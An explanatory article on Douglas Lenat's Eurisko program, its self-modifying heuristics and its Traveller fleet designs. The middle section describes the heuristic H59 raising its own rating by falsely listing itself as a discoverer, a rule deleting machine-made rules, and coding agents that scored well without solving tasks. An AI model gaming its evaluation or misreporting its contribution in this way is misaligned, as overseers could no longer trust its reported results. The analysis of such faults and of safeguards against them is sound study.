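# Eurisko's Traveller fleets and the heuristic that credited itself

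## What Eurisko was and how it rated its own ideas

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new concepts and for new rules to guide its search. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a consultant at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, used it to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. The fleets won in 1981 and 1982. One of the program's own rules, H59, reached a rating of 999, almost the highest possible, by listing itself as a co-discoverer of what other rules had found.

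The Eurisko project dates from 1976. In *EURISKO* (1983), the main paper on the program, Lenat reported work in eight fields, including fleet design, number theory and the layout of three-dimensional computer chips. Unusually, two of the eight were parts of Eurisko itself: its heuristics and its way of storing knowledge. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with conditions and actions (if the situation looks like this, try that). Builders of expert systems at the time got their heuristics by questioning human specialists and typing in the answers. Eurisko also started with heuristics that people had typed in, but it could rate them, alter them and make new ones.

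### AM, and why it ran dry

Lenat came to Eurisko through two earlier programs. The first, Beings, consisted of about a hundred pieces of code, each imitating an expert, that worked together to write other programs. It reproduced a well-known thesis program by Patrick Winston of MIT but could do nothing else, because each "expert" contained only the facts needed for that job. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's profile (Johnson, 1984), Lenat concluded that a known target makes success too easy, so his next program would have no target.

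That program was AM, which Lenat (1976) described in his doctoral thesis, *AM*. It began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with some two dozen fields, most of them blank, and all of AM's work consisted of picking a blank field and running heuristics to fill it. AM kept possible tasks on an agenda, each with reasons in its favour, and took the task with the best reasons.

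*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains how filling in blanks led AM from sets to numbers. AM tested random pairs of sets for equality and nearly always got the answer "false". It had a heuristic for tests that rarely come out true, which was to define a looser version. The existing test took an element from the first set, checked that the second set had it too, removed it from both and repeated. AM dropped the check, so the new test removed one element from each set per round and answered "true" if both sets ran out together. This tested whether the sets had the same number of elements.

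AM arrived at prime numbers through a heuristic: given an interesting function, study the inputs that produce an extreme kind of output. With "divisors of" as the function and sets of two as the output, those inputs are the numbers with exactly two divisors. AM later conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It proved nothing, and Lenat acknowledged in his thesis that AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own.

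AM then slowed down. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1981) reported that 125 of the first 200 concepts AM defined, or 62.5%, were acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for the concept and AM had found something nontrivial about it. Of the next 300, only 29 were acceptable, which is under 10%. AM had started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson's profile later made these percentages familiar. The first is probably less precise than its decimal place suggests, since elsewhere in the same report Lenat put the reasonable share of those 200 concepts at "about half", but the fall is steep either way.

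Lenat concluded that AM had moved too far from the concepts its heuristics covered. Each concept in AM inherited the heuristics of the more general concepts above it, but pairs of primes that differ by two had nothing specific to inherit. AM had defined these pairs through primes, primes through divisors, divisors through multiplication, multiplication through addition, and addition through the union of sets. Set union was the first concept in that chain with heuristics attached, and it had only a few, so AM was doing number theory with rules of thumb about sets.

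He tested this twice, each time adding one heuristic by hand and restarting AM after its 200th concept. A narrow rule against conjectures linking primes with addition kept all 29 good concepts and cut the bad ones from 271 to 260. A broader rule favouring conjectures that link a concept to the terms in its own definition cut the bad ones to 220 but lost two good ones, so the hit rate rose from 9% to 11%. Lenat estimated that a few tens of such rules would have kept AM at its original rate. That is a long extrapolation from two small trials, both of which used rules that a person wrote after seeing where AM went wrong. He and Brown still gave the same diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, tracing AM's limit to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

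If so, a program of this kind has to discover heuristics as well as concepts, and the simplest approach seemed to be to make heuristics another subject for it to explore. In the MIT working paper *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that AM's apparent promise had not held up, and thought it novel that Lenat went back to find out why. Artificial intelligence projects of the period usually attracted attention briefly and were then left alone.

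### What a unit held

Eurisko kept everything it knew in records called units, one for each concept, and each unit had named fields called slots. One of the units that Lenat printed in full describes a weapon from Traveller, the energy gun. He typed it in on 4 June 1981 by editing the unit for the nuclear missile. Some of its slots:

| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes that energy guns belong to |
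| MyIsA | EuriskoUnit | What the record itself is |
| Worth | 100 (at first 500) | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) | How useful the record has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what made the record |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | A pointer to another unit, with the gun's chances of hitting |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Eurisko checked nine weapons and one was an energy gun |

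The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit itself rather than the guns it describes. Lenat wanted the distinction because a program, unlike a person, does not use context to sort out ambiguous statements. "The size of ships is large", for example, has at least six readings, including that each ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the units about ships take up a lot of memory. MyCreator therefore names whoever typed in the unit. The unit has no plain Creator slot, but one would have named the fictional inventor of the energy gun.

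The two ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1000, fell for unrelated reasons. Worth dropped from 500 to 100 because ships that relied on energy guns kept losing simulated battles. Over many tens of battles, it had become clear that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to these guns, and from then on nearly all ships did. MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had once spent time looking for analogies between this unit and other weapons and had got little out of it. In principle, a gun could be useless in battle while its unit led to many useful ideas, or the reverse.

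The fall in Worth also led Eurisko to a new heuristic. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, so Eurisko concluded that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one range is probably not worth having in quantity. Lenat thought this a good heuristic, though the real problem with energy guns was armour. Eurisko had reached a sound rule by blaming the wrong cause, and no one could have detected this from the ratings.

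The papers print only one rating for a heuristic, its Worth, because a heuristic is used only inside the program. The MyCreator slot matters more here. When a heuristic made a new unit, the heuristic's name went into that unit's MyCreator slot. Johnson described how these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but more and more contained the names of heuristics as Eurisko ran. Eurisko could use such records to look for regularities in everything one heuristic had produced. H59 got its rating by tampering with records like these.

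### The control loop

Eurisko ran three nested loops, each of which selected something, worked on it and reviewed the outcome. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chose a task within the topic, such as finding prime numbers that are palindromes. The inner loop chose a heuristic, which was supposed to take about a minute to run.

AM had kept a single agenda of tasks, but Eurisko kept one for each topic. When a heuristic proposed a task about some concept, Eurisko followed the links from that concept to more general ones until it reached a topic, and put the task on that topic's agenda. A task about palindromes went on the agendas for both number theory and aesthetics. Eurisko then stayed with a topic for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. Lenat reasoned that discoveries in a field tend to come in bursts with lulls between them, so a researcher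 who leaves at the first lull will make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

To choose a task, Eurisko took the top one on the agenda and re-examined the reasons for it. Reasons often went stale while a task waited, and new ones hardly ever turned up at this stage, so a task's rating could fall but almost never rise. If it fell below the second task's rating, Eurisko moved the task down the agenda and examined the next one. Once a task stayed on top after this check, Eurisko could stop searching, because re-rating the others would almost never have raised them. User requests went through the same process. They entered the agenda as tasks with a very high rating, but other tasks could still outrank them.

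Next, Eurisko gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to the more general concepts above it, a small fraction of the total. It set limits on time and memory and chose a procedure for running the heuristics that suited the case. If there were only a few, for instance, it had little reason to spend time ordering them. A typical heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test to confirm that it was. If it passed both, its actions could fill in a slot, record a conjecture, define a new unit or propose another task.

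After working on a task, Eurisko ran what Lenat called the post-mortem. It recorded the time and memory used and how many heuristics had succeeded, then decided whether to put the task back on the agenda. A failed task usually went back, along with new tasks whose success might make it possible.

Lenat stored the loop itself as a set of units, originally so that Eurisko could improve its own control code. This helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect endless loops, but its attempts to modify itself always produced bugs.

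### Heuristics as material for other heuristics

Every heuristic was a unit with the same kinds of slots as any other concept, so a rule that could work on a mathematical function could also work on a rule. One example in Lenat's 1981 report lowers the Worth of anything whose results have always been plentiful and useless, which could be the operation of composing two functions or the heuristic that recommends drawing a diagram. Heuristics, which had Worth ratings themselves, did much of the rating, often as one of several actions they took when they ran. For example, the rule about tests that rarely come out true cut the Worth of the test by 10%, halved the Worth of its narrower versions and raised that of its broader ones by 20%.

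The 1983 paper follows one case through the loop. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising any operator with a good record, so Eurisko added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda. A third heuristic then found that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 did, but the slower test no more often, so the change had gained nothing and Eurisko deleted the copy. It then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of the new rules were too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of another.

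A heuristic could also work on itself. One that Lenat labelled R26 was slow and tended to set off a lot of further work. Applying R26 to itself gave Eurisko a version with the added condition that plenty of processor time be available. The new version gained Worth while the original lost it, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

Lenat counted how often this produced anything good when Eurisko applied it to one particular heuristic, which recommends making specialised versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. The heuristic is itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko began specialising it. Lenat then started again from scratch, adding the four new heuristics that Eurisko had given the highest Worth in the first run.

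| New heuristics produced | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and possibly useful | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would almost never run | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The second run needed 75 tasks instead of 500, and 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. This is evidence that Worth ratings were useful for identifying good rules, because the four rules with the highest ratings removed most of the rubbish. They did not increase the number of good heuristics, which was two in both runs. They also did little to stop the harmful ones, and Lenat had to write four more rules by hand to keep those out.

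Lenat had decided early on not to separate "meta-heuristics", which work on rules, from ordinary heuristics, since the same rule could do both jobs. Eurisko nevertheless later defined the class of rules that can operate on other rules, and kept it because running such a rule on rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Lenat called this unfortunate for his philosophy, but in hindsight he could see that testing a heuristic takes longer because the program may first have to create and test a dozen concepts with it.

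### Breaking the rules into small pieces

For the first few years none of this worked. In 1976 Lenat tried applying AM's heuristics to one another, and by his account the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic then had just two working slots, IF and THEN, and each slot held a block of code in the programming language Lisp, often more than a page long. A random change to that much code usually breaks it, whereas AM's mathematical definitions had been only a few lines long, so a random change to one had a fair chance of producing another sensible definition.

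Splitting the blocks into smaller pieces helped. Lenat and his colleagues read through the IF and THEN slots looking for recurring code. Many heuristics, for example, printed a message just before they finished, so the team moved the print commands from the THEN blocks to a new slot, ThenFinallyPrint. They repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and Lenat wrote that the old operations for combining and altering code began to give a high percentage of winners again.

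A slot's name also determines what kind of entry it can hold. An entry in ThenDefineNewConcepts is always a short series of calls that create units and fill them in, so an altered entry will most likely still create units, but different ones. Each unit takes about ten seconds. The bad copy of H12, for example, was a mistake, but it ran, so Eurisko could measure how it did and write a rule against repeating the mistake.

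Lenat did not directly compare the two formats, and much else about the program changed over those six years. The closest figure to a hit rate comes from mathematics, where Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in some 500 hours. The program, and then a person, judged 200 of them interesting. Those 200 included eleven valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot, but Lenat regretted that none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

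With enough kinds of slot, a whole heuristic could be reduced to a single entry. By 1981 Eurisko had almost a thousand kinds. One, DefinedUsing, listed the concepts used to define a unit, and another, GoodConjecUnits, listed the concepts with which the unit shared good conjectures. A heuristic called H99 found that for many units the entries in the first slot also appeared in the second, and it recorded a single link between the two slots. After that, whenever Eurisko defined a concept using divisors, it predicted good conjectures connecting that concept with divisors. A later link of the same sort extended the prediction to inverses, so it also covered multiplication, the inverse of divisors. Lenat pointed out that if these links had been in place when the program first defined primes, it would have had reason to prefer unique factorisation, which concerns multiplication, to Goldbach's conjecture,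 which concerns addition. AM had found both but had no way to predict which would matter more.

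## The heuristic that took credit for other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues excitedly examined it but could not see what was so good about it, so they monitored it as it ran. Whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

Lenat gave the episode one paragraph in the 1983 paper, as an example of the strange bugs that can arise when a program works on its own heuristics, but he did not date it. The label H59 suggests, but does not prove, that the heuristic came before H61, H62 and H63, which he added by hand for Traveller in 1981. This assumes that he numbered heuristics in order, and Eurisko did not always number its creations that way. In a log that Lenat (1981) kept of a run on 20 March 1981, the original heuristics were H1 to H12 and one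 called HAvoid, and the program named its altered copies of H1 "H1-1", "H1-2" and so on.

### From a list of names to a high rating

Eurisko rated its heuristics partly by what they produced. When a heuristic made a conjecture, Eurisko rated the conjecture, then credited every heuristic on its list of discoverers, which raised their Worth.

The weak point was the list, because any rule could write to it and apparently nothing checked the names on it against the rules that had actually done the work. H59 put a false name on the list but did not touch the conjectures or the method of rating them, so it would have risen even if both were entirely sound.

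The paper gives no formula for the credit, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose each discoverer gains 5% of a conjecture's Worth, and twelve different rules, all starting at 500, each make one conjecture rated 900. Each of the twelve gains 45 and ends at 545. H59 also starts at 500 and makes no conjectures, but it adds its name as a discoverer of all twelve. It gains 45 each time, reaching 995 after the eleventh conjecture and the cap of 999 after the twelfth.

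In this version the real discoverers lose no points when H59 adds its name, so their ratings look normal. If Eurisko had instead split the 45 points equally between H59 and the real discoverer, H59 would have needed 23 conjectures to reach the cap, and the other rules would have received half the points they were due, which someone reading the ratings might have noticed.

Real credits were probably smaller than 45 points. In the March log, the Worth of H1 rose from 705 to 713 over about sixty tasks, while Eurisko did little except make variants of H1. The only difference between one variant and H1 was a missing "a" in its short description. The log gives no reason for the rise, but if those eight points were credit for the copies, H1 received them for very little, and H59 must have had its name added to many more than twelve conjectures.

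A Worth of 999 also affected the rest of the program. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run the rule with the higher Worth. H1 set the priority of each task it proposed by averaging its own Worth with that of the concept concerned, so a highly rated rule that worked this way could move its tasks up the agenda. H59's apparent record would also have made it an obvious candidate for generalising, as happened to H12. But the extreme rating also exposed H59. H1 and H2 were rated about 700 in the log, so a rule that had reached 750 by putting its name on other rules' discoveries would have looked only slightly better than they did.

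Lenat's log also shows how names got into such records. Every task on the agenda carried a CreditTo tag naming one or more rules. The tag came from the code of the rule that proposed the task. In H1, for instance, the action that adds a task to the agenda has the name "H1" written into it. When Eurisko made altered copies of H1, most of them credited themselves under their new names, but one still credited H1, and another credited H1-2, an earlier copy. These tags gave credit for tasks, not conjectures, but they show that ordinary code within a rule determined which rule got credit, and that a small edit could change it.

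Lenat did not report how Eurisko arrived at H59. Eurisko could have reached it in a few steps by taking a rule that adds its own name to the conjectures it makes and loosening the rule's conditions until it acted on any new conjecture with a high Worth. If the rule's other actions then failed or were dropped, it would only add its name.

The same kind of record could also get a rule deleted. During the March run Lenat opened H2, a heuristic meant to remove concepts that lead to a lot of garbage. After a task had created new units, H2 looked up what had credit for them and deleted any creditor with a Worth of 175 or lower whose products had never led to anything. H59 would have been safe from a rule like this because it took credit only for conjectures that already had a high rating.

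### Why a safeguard was hard to add

Lenat found this type of fault particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might write, such as a rule to remove false names from the list.

The access was deliberate. Russell Greiner, who built Eurisko's underlying language with Lenat and Greg Harris, described it as the major change from AM. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) describes essentially everything in the program as explicit and easy to modify. The functions for editing facts about circuits or numbers also worked on the program's own components. AM had fixed rules and could not even examine the functions that computed how interesting a concept was, so no rule in AM could have turned into something like H59.

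If a safeguard had been an ordinary heuristic, Eurisko's other rules could have lowered its Worth and edited its slots, as with any other unit. A second safeguard protecting the first would have had the same problem. Lenat therefore put some code in a small "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

How much this protects depends on what he put there, which the paper does not list. If it was only the procedure that turns credit into ratings, H59 would have carried on as before, because it left that procedure intact and gave it a false record. To stop H59, the protected code also has to control the list of discoverers, for example by recording which rule was running when the conjecture appeared and blocking later additions.

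Even then, a rule could earn undeserved credit from accurate records by restating a good conjecture, since it would be the true author of the restatement. Eurisko was prone to something like this. Lenat noted that its "new" concepts very often turned out to be equivalent to old ones, so he had the program compare the defining slots of each new unit with those of existing units. Fair credit therefore also depended on that comparison and on the heuristics that rated conjectures. If any of these could be changed, the evaluator could receive misleading information even if it was itself sound and well protected.

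In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller of Xerox PARC and Eric Drexler of MIT turned this into a general objection. They compared Eurisko with biological and economic systems and saw the self-crediting rule as a parasite, which uses up resources and returns nothing of value. They argued that a frozen layer keeps parasites out only if it contains everything that assigns value. In Eurisko, that included a large share of the heuristics, which could then no longer change.

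Leaving some of the judging rules outside the layer has its own drawback, because rules can still reward each other even if none can reward itself. If one heuristic regularly rates another highly, the second benefits from passing some of its gains back, since the first can help it more when it has more influence. Miller and Drexler called this a kickback and expected kickbacks to arise spontaneously.

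Their alternative was to make credit behave like money. A heuristic would pay for its processing time and for help from other heuristics. It would also charge whatever used it and pass part of the fee to the rules that had created it. No heuristic could create money, so new money would come only from outside, ultimately from people paying for results. In another invented example, two rules start with 500 units each and do nothing except pay each other equal amounts. If each also pays 5 units per round for processing, both run out after 100 rounds. If they could instead raise each other's Worth directly, both could reach 999.

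This is a good answer to rules that reward each other in a closed circle, but it does not by itself deal with H59. A rule that can put its name on other rules' work can also collect their fees, so rules must not be able to alter the record of who created what. Miller and Drexler wanted property rights that no program could break, enforced as strictly as a law of physics. Their scheme therefore still needs a protected layer, but that layer keeps accounts and lets rules that can change judge what is interesting. They presented the scheme as a hypothesis to test.

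*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fault in coding agents that rewrite their own code. One modified agent scored highly without solving the problem it had been given, and such cases were more common when the agents could see the evaluation code. The agents could not alter the procedure that chose which of them to develop further, but this did not prevent the fault.

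### Other faults in a program that edited itself

After H59, Lenat described a bug he thought even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment" on Eurisko's part, a heuristic arose for eliminating all machine-made heuristics as terrible. The problem ended when Eurisko removed that heuristic, which was also machine-made, as one of the first.

Lenat rightly called this lucky, because the damage depended on the order of deletion. If Eurisko had picked at random from, say, eleven machine-made heuristics, it would have deleted an average of five others before this one. The rule also had to apply to itself. If a person had typed it in, or if its MyCreator slot had wrongly named a person, it would presumably have removed every machine-made heuristic and stayed in place. Unlike H59, it could do harm without a false record, because it was a bad generalisation in a program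 that let its rules delete other rules.

Some faults wasted time without distorting any ratings. Johnson described "mutant" heuristics that did little more than trigger themselves over and over, which put the program in an infinite loop. Miller and Drexler relayed Lenat's report that Eurisko consistently got into loops of one sort or another when it ran for long periods. Lenat limited the problem partly by adjusting sets of heuristics by hand.

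A loop like this can be hard to see in the code because it may run through several rules before returning to the start, so Eurisko looked for symptoms. It recorded the average time and memory that each function used, and how much these varied, so it could notice when a function was running far beyond its normal range. The same records showed when a new rule's quick relevance test took longer than the slow test it was meant to avoid. Lenat wrote that this happened many times with rules that other heuristics had made. The method works best for functions with a long history, which a newly made rule does not have.

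The most destructive faults came from experiments on Eurisko's own language, Lisp. Lenat had given the program units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect it used. Two of these functions, EQ and EQUAL, test for sameness. EQ checks only whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, which is quick. EQUAL compares their contents, so two separate lists with the same elements pass. From examples, Eurisko correctly conjectured that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested running EQ first as a shortcut inside EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time, because a small bug in Interlisp made EQUAL much too slow on identical arguments.

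Eurisko also tried the idea on its own code. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function, wherever possible, with one that could often do the same job using fewer resources. From this Eurisko derived a more specific rule, to use EQ instead of EQUAL where it can. EQ is always faster, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the program needs to recognise two separate lists as equal. Most of the replacements Eurisko made were, in Lenat's words, "downright bugs", though occasionally one was an improvement.

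Eurisko went on to find which structures can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then defined the set of everything else. Lisp programmers call the members of this set atoms, which are the names and other indivisible items that make up lists. Eurisko then used its discovery to destroy its own environment by overwriting the CDR of atoms. The CDR of a list is everything after the first element. Because an atom is not a list, overwriting its CDR corrupts data that Lisp needs for other purposes. Lenat compared this with what humankind did after discovering atoms, and added that it was hard to prevent once Eurisko was able to do it.

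A protected layer would have helped little here. It can stop rules from editing certain code, but if that code runs in the same Lisp system as the rules, a rule that corrupts the system can disable the protected code too.

Eurisko learned something from these failures. Besides EQ, it had come to favour NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first, over APPEND, which copies the first list and leaves the original intact. Both EQ and NCONC were quick but sometimes wrong or hazardous, so Eurisko defined a class of fast but dangerous functions. Lenat thought the concept useful for human programmers too.

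Eurisko also learned the heuristic that deleting conditions joined by AND is likely to work only where their order does not matter. It had been generalising Lisp tests by deleting one or more of these conditions, and the results often caused errors. Lisp checks the conditions in order, and programmers sometimes rely on that. For example, a test might check that x is a number and then that x is greater than 5. Without the first check, the second causes an error if x is a list.

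## The fleet contest and how Eurisko was set to work on it

Traveller is a science-fiction role-playing game published by Game Designers' Workshop. Players usually act as the crew of a small ship, but a rulebook called High Guard added warships of up to a million tons. In 1981 the booklet Trillion Credit Squadron turned those rules into a contest between fleets. Each player designs a squadron that costs at most a trillion credits, writes down its specifications and fights other players' squadrons, using dice to resolve combat.

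Lenat entered the tournament at Origins, an annual games convention, in San Mateo, California, on the 4 July weekend of 1981. The tournament had six single-elimination rounds, so it could have had at most 64 entrants. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's notes on the event, lists two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, with different winners and no play-off. Lenat's description of Eurisko as the top-ranked player in the United States is therefore based only on the Origins result.

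Lenat told Johnson that he had never played Traveller before the tournament and did not think he had even watched a game, so he had no experience of his own to type in as heuristics. He had talked to people about the game and then had the program design a fleet.

### The 1981 limits

A player replying to Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, an online forum thread, quoted the limits for 1981 from the booklet:

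- No ship could use equipment above technology level 12.
- The squadron could have at most 200 pilots.
- The squadron had to be capable of jump-3, a faster-than-light move of three parsecs.
- Every ship and small craft had to be capable of 1-G acceleration.
- The squadron had to be able to refuel from gas giants.

*Note to Self* gives 100 pilots instead of 200. The booklet is the better source, but Lenat's stated limit of 100 ships per fleet would follow from either figure, depending on whether a ship needed one pilot or two.

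The technology level determined which equipment a designer could buy and how much room it took up. For example, the smallest meson gun, a weapon that ignores armour, weighs 1,950 tons and costs 2.88 billion credits at level 12, but 900 tons and 640 million credits at level 13. These figures come from *High Guard III*, Donald McKinney's draft of a later edition, and may differ from those of 1980.

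The jump requirement took up the most space. A ship that jumped under its own power needed 4% of its hull for a jump-3 drive and another 30% for fuel, so about a third of it was unavailable for weapons or armour. But the rule applied to the squadron as a whole, so ships without jump drives were legal if the squadron included tenders or carriers to transport them. The refuelling rule also left some choice, since ships able to collect and process fuel had to hold only 10% of the fleet's total.

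Within these limits, a player designed each type of ship, including its size, armour, engines, fuel, computer, weapons and backup systems, and decided how many of each type to buy. A trillion credits paid for twenty ships at 50 billion each or a hundred at 10 billion.

### One round of combat

At the start of a round, each side divides its ships between a battle line and a reserve. Ships in the line can fire and be fired on, while those in the reserve are normally safe. The side with the initiative, which depends partly on how agile its fleet is, chooses short or long range. Both sides then fire at the same time, so a ship destroyed in a round still fires in that round.

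Weapons fire in batteries, which are groups of the same weapon with a combined strength called a factor. Turrets and the larger mountings called bays give factors up to 9. A spinal mount, a very large gun built along the length of the ship, can have a higher factor, but a ship can have only one. Each battery has to hit its target, get past the target's active defences, and then do damage.

To hit, the attacker rolls two dice and needs at least a certain number. The Eurisko unit that Lenat printed for the energy gun's attack lists these numbers. At short range, a battery of factor 1 needs 8, factor 5 needs 6 and factor 9 needs 4. According to *#TravellerRPG Tuesday* (2022), a blog post on High Guard combat, the attacker adds to the roll for having the better computer and subtracts the target's agility. Small targets are also harder to hit. (The post labels its rules as the 1979 edition. The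 1981 tournament used the 1980 edition, so some details may differ.)

Agility is a rating for dodging, from 0 to 6. To calculate it, the designer takes the energy points left after powering the ship's weapons, screens and computer, divides them by 1% of the ship's tonnage, and rounds down. A 10,000-ton ship with 290 points left has an agility of 2, the same as it would have with 200. Agility cannot exceed the rating of the ship's engines.

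The effect is not proportional, because extreme rolls on two dice are rare. For a factor-5 energy gun at short range, with equal computers on both sides, it works out like this:

| Target | Roll needed | Chance of a hit | Average shots per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility 0 | 6 or more | 72% | 1.4 |
| Agility 2 | 8 or more | 42% | 2.4 |
| Agility 4 | 10 or more | 17% | 6 |
| Agility 6 | 12 | 3% | 36 |
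| Agility 6, with a further 1 off for small size | 13 | 0 | No shot can hit |

After a hit, the attacker rolls again to get past the defences, which vary by weapon. Sandcasters, which throw out clouds of particles, work against lasers, energy guns and missiles. Beams, repulsors and nuclear dampers also work against missiles, and meson screens work against meson guns. No active defence works against particle accelerators, so only armour protects against them. In Eurisko's table, a factor-5 energy gun needs a roll of 4 or more to get through factor-5 sandcasters, but 8 or more against factor 9.

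For damage, the attacker rolls on one or more of three tables: surface explosion, radiation and interior explosion. Low rolls do the most harm, so the target's armour is added to the roll. Any battery of factor 9 or lower adds another 6, so small weapons mostly wear a ship down by knocking out its guns and fuel. A nuclear missile subtracts 6 on the surface table, which cancels that penalty. An energy gun has no such modifier, so a ship needs six fewer points of armour to be as well protected against it as against a nuclear missile. Such armour had lowered the Worth of energy guns in Eurisko's simulations.

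Spinal mounts avoid the 6-point penalty and get extra damage rolls. In the blog post's example, a dreadnought's meson gun rolls 17 times on each of two tables after one successful shot. Meson guns also ignore armour. For these reasons, players wanted one on every ship.

A damaged ship could withdraw to the reserve and repair itself while others held the line. Repairs could be slow (one player in *Eurisko and TCS* puts the repair time for a fairly small spinal mount at about 43 rounds) but could matter in a long battle. If nothing in a side's line could still shoot, the enemy broke through and attacked its reserve. In *Wargame Wednesday* (2012), a High Guard battle written up as a story, for example, one defending boat stays in the line while the others withdraw for repairs. When a particle accelerator destroys that boat, the attacker immediately heads for the ones under repair.

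### Why the design decided most battles

High Guard has no map, and ships do not manoeuvre around each other. During a battle, a player mainly chooses the range (if he has the initiative), which ships go in the line and what they shoot at. Housman (1982), who ran these tournaments, complained in a draft of proposed changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that tactics consisted of a two-line formation with little room for variation. Lenat called most of the battles tactically trivial.

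Luck mattered less than in most dice games because the fleets had so many weapons. If a thousand batteries fire and each needs a 12 to hit, they will score about 28 hits on average, and between 23 and 33 about two-thirds of the time. Players could also use a statistical method that replaced the rolls with the expected number of hits. With that method, two players who knew each other's designs could often work out who would win before they started.

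Some experienced players disagree about whether the tactics are simple. In *Eurisko and TCS*, one argues that a player effectively makes a single decision each round and that a computer could make it by counting probable hits. Another replies that this fails for a fleet with specialised ships, which should stay in reserve until the enemy presents the one target they suit, but still thinks that most of the battle is decided when the fleets are designed. The disagreement matters for Eurisko because its simulated fleets also needed a way to choose their lines and targets, and Lenat did not explain how they did it.

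The best design depended on the enemy's design. Suppose a ship carries 20 plasma guns, one kind of energy gun. In *High Guard III*, a single plasma gun at technology level 12 makes a factor-3 battery, and all 20 together make a factor-7 battery. By Eurisko's table for short range, 20 separate guns would score nearly 12 hits per round on a target with agility 0, while the combined battery would score at most one. Against agility 6, each separate gun would need a 13 and could never hit, while the combined battery would need an 11, which comes up once in 12 tries. The combined battery also gets through sandcasters much more easily than a single gun does. Neither arrangement is better in general, and this is only one of about fifty choices for each ship.

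### The expected answer

The game's designers had also used a computer. According to Lenat, their detailed linear programming model convinced them that the best fleet was about 20 "behemoths". Most of the tournament's entrants had come to much the same conclusion and brought fleets of about 20 ships, each with one huge spinal mount, light armour, fairly high agility and many laser-type secondary weapons. Housman recalled that many people had expected wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" to win.

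Linear programming finds the quantities that maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. This suits the budget, because the prices and tonnages of components mostly add up. It suits combat less well, because one more point of agility is worth little to a sluggish ship but can make a small, fast one impossible to hit, and leftover energy is worth nothing until there is enough for a whole point of agility. No fixed weight per point of agility represents either effect. This may be why the model favoured the wrong kind of fleet, but Lenat did not report what it maximised, and his paper is this report's only source on the model.

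Lenat thought people designed such fleets because they applied rules that hold for real warships, and that a program without common sense would have fewer preconceptions. There were also far too many possible fleets to search systematically. With 50 parameters per ship and about ten values for each, there are about 10^50 ways to design one ship, and a fleet could have up to a hundred different designs.

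### What Lenat typed in

Lenat added 146 units by hand to teach Eurisko the game. At about half a page each, they came to some 70 pages. Many described equipment, such as meson guns, sandcasters and computers. Others described the kinds of damage a ship could take, and eleven units with names like HandleFuelDamage and HandleCrewDamage dealt with the consequences. Some units were very general, including Game, Weapon and TwoPersonGame. Lenat later added tic-tac-toe and Go to check that the general ones applied to games other than Traveller.

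The units also contained the design rules. For example, the unit for the energy gun pointed to another called NEnergyGuns, which limited the number of energy guns on a ship to the ship's tonnage divided by 100. NEnergyGuns also stored the guns' power requirements and the average number that ships carried. If a rule about all weapons changed, Lenat could edit the unit for weapon types, and the units for the energy gun and every other weapon would inherit the change.

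Lenat printed two units in full, and their creation times are 13.5 minutes apart. At that pace, all 146 units would have taken about 33 hours. But he made these two by copying and editing the corresponding missile units, so the first unit of each kind probably took longer.

Three of the 146 units were the heuristics H61, H62 and H63, which managed the simulated battles. One checked whether a battle was over, one tried to predict the outcome and one looked for endless loops. They did this partly by comparing the strengths of the two sides after each round. Eurisko could declare one side the winner if it was always ahead and its lead kept growing, or call a draw if neither side's strength changed much for several rounds.

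Without rules for stopping early, the simulations could have taken very long, since Housman reported tournament games that ran for 400 or even 550 rounds with no result. These rules could give the wrong verdict, for instance if the losing side would have recovered by repairing its ships behind the line.

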